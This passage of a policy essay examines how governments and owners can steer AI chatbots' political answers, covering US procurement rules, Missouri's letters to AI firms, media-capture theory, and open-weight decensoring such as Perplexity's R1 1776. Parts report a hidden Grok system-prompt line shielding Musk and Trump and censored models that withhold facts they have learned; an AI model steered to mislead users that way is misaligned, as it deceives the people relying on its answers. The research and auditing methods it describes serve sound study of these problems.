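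Agencies could use the optional requests to find steering that outsiders can't see. If xAI had sold Grok to an agency under these rules in February 2025, the agency could have asked for the prompt and found the line that protected Musk and Trump from unfavourable sources. But the vendor is accountable to the agency, not the public. An administration that benefited from such an instruction would have little reason to ask about it, or to object if it found out.

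If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract, and the order requires the vendor to pay the cost of removing its system. Vought also told agencies to describe the requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly misstates its compliance with a material term. A company that certified its model as neutral would take on that risk, although the government would have to prove that the company knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

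### How agencies wrote the rules into contracts

On May 8, 2026, about two months after the deadline, the Energy Department sent its contracting officers a standard clause. The department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) defines neutrality without naming any ideology. The AI must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint in its default behavior", although users can still ask for a particular perspective. The contractor has to test for bias, with paired prompts where feasible, and check compliance at least once a year unless the department sets another schedule. A contractor that breaches the clause gets time to correct the problem at its own expense. If it fails to do so, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system and record the failure where future buyers can see it.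 The clause doesn't yet apply to the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories.

This definition is fairer than the order's, but it has the same problem with settled facts. If an employee asks whether burning fossil fuels is warming the planet, the truth-seeking principle requires a plain yes. An official who disliked that answer could argue that it disfavours a viewpoint, and the clause doesn't rank the principles.

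In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that agencies across the government use, issued a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that named DEI as a dogma and dropped the order's exception for judgments that users request or can see. The draft let GSA test a system at any time for "unsolicited ideological content" and keep its questions and methods secret. The law firm Baker Botts objected that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. The draft also barred the AI from refusing government requests on the basis of the company's own policies, so an agency could have demanded a neutral model and then used it to write one-sided material.

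A second draft, in June, extended the ban on partisan judgments to system prompts and the documents a model retrieves. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out that contractors, rather than the model's developer, often set these. The change would have closed a gap, but many contractors resell models they didn't build. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a contractors' coalition saying its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

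GSA issued its clause on September 28 and dropped most of the neutrality requirement. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on October 19 and that formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, will follow.

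| Text | Names an idea as ideological | Allows a slant that the user requests or can see |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Yes, DEI and related ideas | Yes |
| Budget office memorandum, December 2025 | No | Yes |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes, DEI | No such exception |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No | Only if the user requests it |
| GSA clause, September 2026 | No | No ban on partisan judgments |

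Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and thought it showed how unworkable the requirement had been (Will, 2026). But the order still tells agencies to buy only models that follow its principles. Although GSA removed the list of principles from the clause, contractors still have to provide documentation about them on request.

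GSA has also kept its power to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses. Because those other factors aren't written down, a company can't easily show that it meets the standard. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the June draft let GSA suspend a system until the contractor fixed the problem, whereas the new clause lets it do so "at any time". Although the new clause requires less of vendors, it gives officials more discretion.

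### The Missouri letters

An official can pressure AI companies without buying anything from them. Two weeks before Trump signed the order, the office of Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) complained that three of the chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, had put Trump last and that another had refused to answer. The office wrote to four companies, so it seems to have accused at least one whose chatbot hadn't ranked Trump last.

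The letter relied on Missouri's consumer-protection law, which forbids false advertising and deception, and argued that Microsoft's statements to customers about its services might be inaccurate. It also suggested that Microsoft could lose the immunity that federal law gives to "neutral publishers", though that immunity doesn't depend on neutrality and probably doesn't cover text written by a company's own chatbot. Bailey's office asked for "voluntary compliance" with a demand for every document about the design decisions and training data behind the unfavourable ranking.

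The complaint had some merit. Ranking presidents on antisemitism takes a value judgment, and a neutral chatbot would have described each president's record and left the ranking to the user. But the letter objected that the answer was wrong about Trump. It listed his support for Israel, his Jewish relatives and his decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem as facts that the chatbots had disregarded. Ranking Trump first would have been no more neutral, but nothing in the letter suggests that Missouri would have objected to that. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* says the real complaint was that the companies weren't censoring their models enough when it came to Trump.

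### How a promise becomes a legal hook

The Microsoft letter attributes to the companies a claim that their chatbots gather facts and present them "free from distortion or bias", but it doesn't quote a promise of neutrality. Missouri's case would have been easier to make if Microsoft had said this in an advertisement. When a company has promised neutrality, an official can cite an answer he dislikes as proof that the promise was false, and use consumer law to demand documents or threaten a fine. He can get the answer changed without winning in court if changing it costs the company less than fighting.

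In the deterrence model, a promise of neutrality raises p × L, the owner's expected loss from steering. The Missouri letters suggest that it can also raise R, the government's penalty for refusing to steer, by giving officials a respectable reason to impose one. Suppose a company gains nothing from softening its chatbot's answers about the president, and expects a loss of 12 from the chance that outsiders notice. If refusing would bring an investigation that costs the company 15, it is better off softening the answers. The neutrality promise contributes to this outcome when officials use it to justify the investigation.

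A vague neutrality promise is the easiest to exploit, because an official can find some answer among millions that looks biased. The company has a defence if its promise is exact. For example, if Microsoft had promised to handle the same request the same way for every president, and had published test results, Missouri would have needed to find a pair of requests that Copilot treated differently.

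### The arguments over the federal rules

Supporters see the federal rules as the government using a customer's ordinary right to choose. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protecting Americans from answers that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Under the order, the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but shouldn't buy ones that put ideology before truth. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer taxpayers' questions has good reason to reject one that favours a party. The disclosure rules also cover system prompts and training, and they apply equally to Musk's company and OpenAI.

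Critics reply that the buyer decides what counts as neutral. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that she supported testing models for bias but didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could use the phrase to reject any content they considered ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final GSA clause was much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

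The rules might also affect people who never use a government chatbot. Training a separate model for federal customers is expensive, so a developer may prefer to adjust the model it sells to everyone. Chinese developers seem to do this when they publish models shaped by their government's content rules. A developer could limit the effect on consumers by giving agencies their own system prompt and leaving the consumer version unchanged. But the order concerns how developers build their models, and a prompt may not satisfy an official who objects to the training.

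The pressure on a vendor depends partly on what it could lose. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that, shortly before the March draft, all federal agencies were told to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had been in a dispute with the Defense Department, which reportedly insisted on the right to use its model for "all lawful purposes". The dispute showed vendors that they could lose the whole federal market over a disagreement with one department, although this disagreement wasn't about neutrality.

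It's difficult to tell whether the rules have changed any model's answers. The best test would give the same paired prompts to models from before July 2025 and after March 2026, in both the consumer and the government versions. Audits designed for other purposes don't suggest a large shift. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models scored similarly on Anthropic's prompt pairs in late 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI's model still overwhelmingly chose Democrats in the autumn 2026 ballot test. Grok appears to have moved right, but its owner wanted that anyway. None of these tests would have detected a narrower change, such as milder criticism of the president.

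### The First Amendment and informal pressure

The free-speech group FIRE argues in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* that AI output is speech, which the government should not rewrite. It cites Missouri's letter to OpenAI as an example of officials pressing developers to change answers to suit their political preferences. The Supreme Court has long held that such pressure can violate the First Amendment even if no law requires the company to obey. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), it ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable books and hinted at prosecution. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it held unanimously that officials can't use threats against private companies to punish or suppress views they dislike.

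Missouri had made a similar argument. It had sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts, and the letter to Microsoft cites that case as a point of pride. The Supreme Court rejected the suit in 2024 because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that they were likely to suffer harm traceable to the officials. Chatbot users would face the same obstacle, and a changed answer is harder to notice than a removed post because a user who gets a gentler answer about the president never sees the harsher one it replaced. Only the company is likely to have the evidence to sue, and a company that wants government contracts may prefer not to.

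Officials have legal arguments too. The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, but a ranking of presidents is an opinion, which is hard to prove false. Officials may question and criticise companies if they don't threaten them, but a letter that mentions a consumer-protection statute and the loss of immunity goes beyond criticism. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as its developer's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, said she wasn't yet prepared to treat the chatbot's answers as speech.

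The procurement rules are easier to defend, because the government has wide freedom to decide what it pays for. It has less freedom to use its money to control what a contractor does elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the requirement affected what they could say outside the programme. By that reasoning, an agency could probably require a neutral chatbot for its own staff, but not changes to the ChatGPT that the public uses. But a developer might make those changes without being required to.

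### A rule that would also check the government

A neutrality rule limits officials only if others can see how they apply it. GSA could publish the questions, answers and grading rules after each test. The software industry group BSA made a similar request when it urged GSA to use widely available methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". According to Letson and colleagues, the June draft would have required GSA to explain its reasons for ending a contract. That would help the contractor, but a journalist couldn't check those reasons without seeing the test.

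Somebody outside the administration also has to judge disputes. A contractor can already challenge a termination before a contract appeals board or a federal court, but only after losing the business, and a company that quietly changes its answers to keep the contract has no termination to challenge. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government, so a citizen who believes that an agency has bought a chatbot biased towards the president can't rely on it. Black residents of Jackson, by contrast, could use the Fairness Doctrine to challenge a television station once a court had allowed them to take part in the proceedings. An independent panel that accepted complaints from anyone, and whose members the president couldn't dismiss, would be a better judge than the agency that buys the system.

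Vendors may have to report changes they made to satisfy a foreign government or an American state, but M-26-04 doesn't cover changes requested by federal officials. This gap would be simple to close. A rule meant to restrain the government would require vendors to publish both federal requests and informal ones such as Missouri's.

The rule should not name any ideology, and its tests should cover criticism of the government that wrote it. A tester could ask a chatbot for the strongest criticism of Trump's record on antisemitism and of Biden's, and publish the results. Missouri's attorney general would have a legitimate complaint if the chatbot readily attacked Trump but made excuses for Biden, but not if it was equally hard on both, even if he disliked the answer.

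## Many models and open weights as an alternative safeguard

If every AI has to be neutral, somebody has to judge whether it is, and a government can use that power for its own ends. Supporters of model pluralism would rather do without a judge. They think people are safe as long as they can choose among many independently controlled models, even if some are openly partisan. A country with a socialist newspaper and a conservative one can have well-informed voters although neither paper is neutral. With many chatbots, an owner who steers one controls only that one, and a government that wants to bury a scandal has to suppress it in all of them.

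### Why silencing many outlets is expensive

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models how a government might pay newspapers and television to bury a scandal. Suppose every news outlet has proof that the government did something disgraceful, and the government can offer each outlet a payment to keep quiet. The audience for the story is worth an amount a, which is split equally among the outlets that publish it. The others earn nothing from it. If even one outlet publishes, all the voters find out and remove the government, which then loses r, the value of staying in office.

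To suppress a story, the government has to pay each outlet as if it were the only one. Suppose there are four outlets and the audience is worth 12. An outlet that expects the other three to accept knows that if it refuses, it will be the only one with the story and will earn the full 12. It therefore won't keep quiet for less than 12, even though an equal share of the audience is worth only 3. The same is true of the others, so every additional outlet adds 12 to the government's bill.

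Governments also find it hard to hand over money openly, and may have to reward an owner indirectly, for example with a helpful regulation. Besley and Prat use τ for the government's cost of delivering a benefit worth 1 to an outlet. With n outlets, the government can afford to silence them all only if n × τ × a is no greater than r. The table uses an audience worth 12 (a) and an office worth 50 (r).

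| Outlets | Cost if τ = 1 | Affordable? | Cost if τ = 2 | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Yes | 24 | Yes |
| 2 | 24 | Yes | 48 | Yes |
| 4 | 48 | Yes | 96 | No |
| 5 | 60 | No | 120 | No |

Peru provides some support for the theory. Besley and Prat cite research on the records of Vladimiro Montesinos, an intelligence chief who paid bribes for President Fujimori's government. He paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians. Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries and found that heads of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years where newspaper ownership was concentrated and 5.3 years where it wasn't. They warn that this doesn't establish a cause, and a long-serving ruler may well have concentrated the press himself.

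Their theory even gives some support to partisan media. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that ideological divisions among outlets could make it more expensive to silence them all, as long as voters were flexible about which outlet they used.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Outlets can hide a true story but can't invent one, so the audience believes what it reads.
- People want the story and will go to whichever outlet has it.
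- One honest outlet is enough to inform every voter.
- The outlets are the same size and make their decisions independently.
- The government can pay outlets but can't threaten them.

### A few apps with most of the users

Some AI chatbots are used far more than others. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports the analytics company Similarweb's estimates of visits to chatbot websites in September 2026. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which used Similarweb data for July to September and also counted mobile apps.

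| Chatbot | Share of website visits | Share of website and app visits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| Grok | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Copilot | 1.5% | Not counted |
| Perplexity | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The two measures disagree about ChatGPT because most people seem to use it through the app. Graphite counted about 61 billion visits to ChatGPT in September, roughly ten times Similarweb's figure for the website alone. All these numbers are estimates, and a visit can be anything from one quick question to an afternoon of work.

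Economists convert unequal shares into an equivalent number of equal competitors by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares. The website figures work out to about 2.6 equal chatbots, and the figures that include apps to about 1.5. In the example above, a government that could easily reward companies could silence four, which is more than either figure.

Unequal size also means that one honest chatbot may not inform everyone. A newspaper's scoop is public and other people repeat it, whereas a chatbot answers each user in private. If only Perplexity gave full answers about a scandal, those answers would be available in about 1% of chatbot visits, and users of other chatbots would have to hear of it from journalists or social media. A government could therefore concentrate on ChatGPT and Gemini and ignore the smaller services.

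However, users do switch. ChatGPT had 71.8% of website visits in October 2025, and in the following eleven months Gemini's share nearly doubled and Claude's quadrupled. Constantin's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026) described the market in July as splintering, but Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable* points out that ChatGPT had regained some of its share since April.

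Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Claude then rose to first place in Apple's American App Store. Anthropic may have gained users by resisting the government, much as the last honest newspaper would in the theory. But the dispute wasn't about Claude's political answers, and Anthropic had also just advertised during the Super Bowl.

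### Defaults on phones and in search

Many people use whichever chatbot comes with their phone, browser or search engine instead of choosing one. Google shows AI-written summaries (AI Overviews) in 62% of American searches, according to Graphite, and the market shares above don't include these. Infobae considers distribution through Google's other products decisive in Gemini's growth.

Being the default doesn't guarantee success. Microsoft built Copilot into Windows and Office, yet Copilot's share of website visits fell by half a percentage point in a year. Website visits are a poor measure of Copilot's use, since people can use it inside those programs without opening a browser. But the figures suggest that many people with Copilot on their computers still visit ChatGPT.

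Defaults can weaken pluralism by keeping people with a steered model even after better ones become available. In Besley and Prat's theory, an outlet that suppresses a story loses its audience to the outlet that publishes it. But someone who reads the summary at the top of a search page may never learn that another AI would have answered differently, so the company that wrote the summary doesn't lose that reader.

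### How one government can press many firms

A government that can threaten companies doesn't have to pay each one to stay silent. The Chinese government can write content rules for 600 companies with little more effort than for six. Adding competitors under the same regulator therefore gives users much less protection than the theory predicts.

The government may also leave small companies alone until they become important. In mid-2025 the China Media Project found that the international version of Manus, an AI agent from a company based in China, freely discussed Tiananmen and criticism of Xi Jinping. It attributed this to Manus's limited success, and expected the company to face the same demands as DeepSeek if it grew. If that is right, uncensored products will mostly be ones that few people use. Besley and Prat similarly conclude that when news outlets differ in their ability to find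 stories, a government bribes only the best ones.

The American government faces more legal limits on its power, but it has jurisdiction over the companies that serve nearly the whole market. Six of the seven chatbots in the table belong to American companies, and together they receive about 96% of visits by either measure. Only 8.8% of the visits that Graphite counted came from the United States, so most of the world's chatbot users depend on companies that a single foreign government could pressure.

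Governments can also easily reward some of these companies. Besley and Prat expect an outlet to be easier to influence if the government can help its owner's other businesses. They cite the carmaker Fiat, which controlled two of Italy's three leading newspapers until 2003 and could gain from limits on Asian car imports. Google faces competition regulators, Microsoft sells software to government departments, and Elon Musk's company launches rockets for them. Each can gain or lose far more from a government decision than its chatbot earns from political questions.

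Pluralism is therefore a stronger safeguard when the companies answer to different governments. DeepSeek is a poor source on Tiananmen, but an American president would find it hard to make DeepSeek hide an American scandal. Access to one Chinese, one American and one European model, even if all three are slanted, may protect a user better than access to six American ones. But this protects people only if they consult the foreign models, and DeepSeek has no more than 4% of the traffic.

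### Users who want a model that agrees with them

In Besley and Prat's model, outlets lose money when they suppress a story because their readers want to read it. But supporters of the government may prefer not to hear it. If half of the audience feels this way, an outlet that breaks the story gains 6 instead of 12, and with τ at 1 the government can afford to silence eight outlets instead of four. Besley and Prat acknowledge other research in which readers look for confirmation of their beliefs and more competition can increase bias.

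A serious problem with relying on partisan models to check each other is that people who want agreement have little reason to compare them. Grok and GPT chose opposite parties almost every time in the autumn 2026 ballot test, so someone who used both might see the case for each party. But a Republican who used only Grok and a Democrat who used only GPT would each see one side.

Competing companies' models may also share a slant. Most of the models that Potter and colleagues tested favoured the same presidential candidate, and Waight and colleagues found traces of the same Chinese state media in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If companies train their models on much the same text, competition between them doesn't give users a range of views.

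### How open weights lower the cost of entry

Besley and Prat also let the number of outlets vary. New ones open as long as they can expect to cover their costs. Suppose there is an even chance that outlets will find a story worth 12, so the industry's expected income is 6. If opening an outlet costs 2, three can survive, and a government that can afford to silence four will control the news. If opening one costs 1, six can survive, which is more than the government can afford to silence.

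The cost of training a leading AI model keeps most newcomers out. A developer that publishes its weights reduces that cost for other companies, which can start from the finished model and change its political answers without the developer's permission.

### Retraining DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025. The next month Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a copy retrained to remove Chinese censorship. It named the copy R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The censorship affected business questions as well as political ones. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of a user who asks what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to Nvidia's share price.

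Perplexity started with a list of about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. It built software to recognise questions about them, collected 40,000 such prompts in several languages, and trained DeepSeek's R1 further on replacement answers. It changed only the post-training, so the model kept whatever it had learned from the original data. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity didn't disclose where the replacement answers came from.

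Perplexity then tested the new model on more than 1,000 questions in several languages. Human and AI judges estimated how likely it was to dodge a question or give an overly sanitised answer. On the model's download page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity describes the model's information as "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and reports that its maths and reasoning were as good as the original's. But a test for evasion can't show that the answers were accurate or unbiased.

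### What independent checks found

Outsiders could check Perplexity's claims, and they reached mixed conclusions. *R1dacted* (2025) tested R1 1776 on a set of 10,030 questions that the original R1 had censored. R1 1776 didn't refuse any of them or give any of R1's stock replies.

The researchers also compared the accuracy of R1 1776 and the original R1 on 600 of the questions, after finding a way to make the original answer. Two OpenAI models acted as judges, and they rated the original more accurate 58% and 63% of the time. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. AI judges make mistakes too, but the result suggests that Perplexity had more success getting the model to answer than teaching it the facts.

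In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared a smaller version of R1 1776 with a compressed copy, in which each of the model's numbers is stored in less memory to make it cheaper to run. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics, most of them sensitive in China, and the uncompressed model refused none of the ten. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service had been running the compressed copy, although Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed model during development. The company had fixed this by April 8, 2025.

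The China Media Project (2025) had already tested Perplexity's free version in early March. R1 1776's English answers on most disputed subjects were more nuanced than the original model's, but its Chinese answers had hardly changed. They still included the claim that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times" and praise for the government's record in Xinjiang. The cause may have been the compressed model, which Perplexity hadn't yet fixed, or the retraining may have worked less well in Chinese. The *R1dacted* count wouldn't settle the matter, because it covered refusals and stock replies and could have missed a fluent answer that defended the official position.

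Perplexity at least tried to remove the censorship. When the China Media Project tested a trial version of R1 that Nvidia offered to businesses, it found no sign of retraining. According to its product information, Nvidia left customers to adapt the model themselves. Bespoke Labs, a Californian company, used R1 to train a new model, which gave answers with the same position on Taiwan. They advised users to keep an open mind about the island's status, then said it was part of China. Retraining a very large model is expensive, so many companies may never do it.

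### Recovering what a model withholds

A censored model may still contain facts it won't tell users. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues studied this in two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family (*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, 2026). They wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and listed more than 1,500 facts that good answers might include. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, so they had evidently learned at least some of the facts.

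Several of the methods the researchers tried made the models' answers considerably more truthful, and the most successful also worked on larger Chinese models, including a version of DeepSeek R1. The censored models were surprisingly good at recognising their own false answers when asked to check them. No method eliminated false answers entirely.

Casademunt and colleagues took their list of facts from an OpenAI model and used other AI models to check it and grade the answers, so an error that these models shared could have affected the results. They also chose questions that the Qwen model answered badly, so their figures don't describe its ordinary behaviour. The study still gives auditors a way to distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that withholds it. Withholding is useful evidence of steering, because a developer can plausibly blame a gap in its model's knowledge on its sources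 but has more trouble explaining why the model withholds a fact it has learned.

### A fixed copy to compare with the hosted service

*R1dacted* tested QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, on local machines and counted only 13 clear refusals in 10,030 questions. Alibaba's website censored many more with the same model, so the extra restrictions must have come from the service. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders can't easily tell a service's restrictions from the model's own when the model is closed.

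If Grok's owner published the current weights, the same comparison could separate the effects of Grok's hidden instructions from those of its training. Testers would first need to confirm that the service ran the published version, since Perplexity's customers received a copy that behaved differently.

Open weights help much less in explaining where a model's slant came from. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) call DeepSeek's models "at best 'open weights'" because the company kept its training data and parts of the training process private. A tester can show that the model repeats an official claim about Taiwan and still not know whether DeepSeek selected pro-government text, trained the model to give that answer, or both.

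### The limits of openness

Most people will never run a model themselves. Perplexity's page listed about 57,000 downloads of R1 1776 in a month, while the leading chatbots receive more than 76 billion visits. One download can serve many users if a company builds a product on it, but those users then depend on that company's choices. The largest models also need expensive hardware. The full R1 was too big for the China Media Project's own computers, so it had to test smaller versions on them.

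The methods used to remove a slant from a model can also add one. With different replacement answers, Perplexity's method could have made R1 defend the American government as strongly as the original model defended the Chinese one. *R1dacted* showed that other models could learn R1's censorship from examples in their training data. Users can learn very little from a label such as "uncensored". In February 2025 the China Media Project found subtler propaganda techniques even in copies of R1 that carried that label.

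Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so developers looking for a free alternative to ChatGPT may end up with one shaped by Chinese rules. When DeepSeek released its more tightly controlled version of R1 in May 2025, one analysis firm thought it good enough to make China the world leader in open models. Because the weights are open, other people can correct such a model, but the state's influence still spreads wherever they don't. Western and other independent developers could reduce the problem by publishing strong open models.

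### Comparing the two safeguards

| | Neutrality commitment in each model | Many models and open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Testers can compare a model's answers with its developer's promise | Testers can see that models disagree, but not which one is slanted |
| Exit | Users may have nowhere better to go if the promise fails | Users can switch, and skilled users can run their own copy |
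| Cost to users | Low, because auditors do most of the checking | Higher, because users must consult several models and judge between them |
| Resistance to a determined state | Poor where the state controls the company | Poor under one government, better across borders and with downloaded copies |

Relying on many models is hardest on people with little time, because they have to compare the answers themselves. A political researcher can put the same question to five chatbots, but someone who wants to know what a ballot measure would do may ask only one. A neutral answer gives that person a reasonable account of both sides without extra work. This is the best argument for neutrality in the most widely used apps, although the person still depends on someone else to have checked that those apps are neutral.

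Pluralism does more than a neutrality commitment to help users leave. If OpenAI broke its promise of objectivity, publicity might embarrass the company, but users could protect themselves immediately only if there were other good chatbots to use. The risk of losing users also gives OpenAI a stronger reason to keep its promise. In the deterrence model, competition therefore raises L, the owner's loss from being caught.

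An old copy of an open model probably protects users from a determined state better than any promise of neutrality. A government can order a company to change its chatbot overnight, but it can't easily find and delete every copy of a model that people have already downloaded. The government can still block websites, restrict hardware and punish users. A downloaded copy also becomes less useful over time because it has no information about events after its training.

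### Using rivals and promises together

In Besley and Prat's model, an honest outlet gains readers because it has proof of its story. A chatbot's answer rarely comes with proof, and a user who sees two chatbots disagree may believe the one he already likes. An audited promise of neutrality could help him tell which one is more trustworthy. If one company softened its chatbot's answers about the president and another didn't, testers could give both chatbots matched requests about the president and his opponents and publish the results. The company that had kept its promise would then have a better chance of attracting the other's users.

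Rival models also make a neutrality audit more informative, because a change in one company's chatbot is more suspicious if the others haven't changed. Auditors would have an even better baseline if each developer deposited a copy of its retired models with an independent archive. They could then rerun old tests on those models without requiring the company to publish its weights.

A government could damage this arrangement by requiring every model to meet one official definition of neutrality. The models would become more alike, and testers would have fewer independent answers to compare. Fisher and colleagues count diversity across models as one way to approximate neutrality. Allowing partisan models would preserve that diversity, provided that they declared their viewpoint and that no phone or search engine made one of them the default for people who hadn't chosen it.
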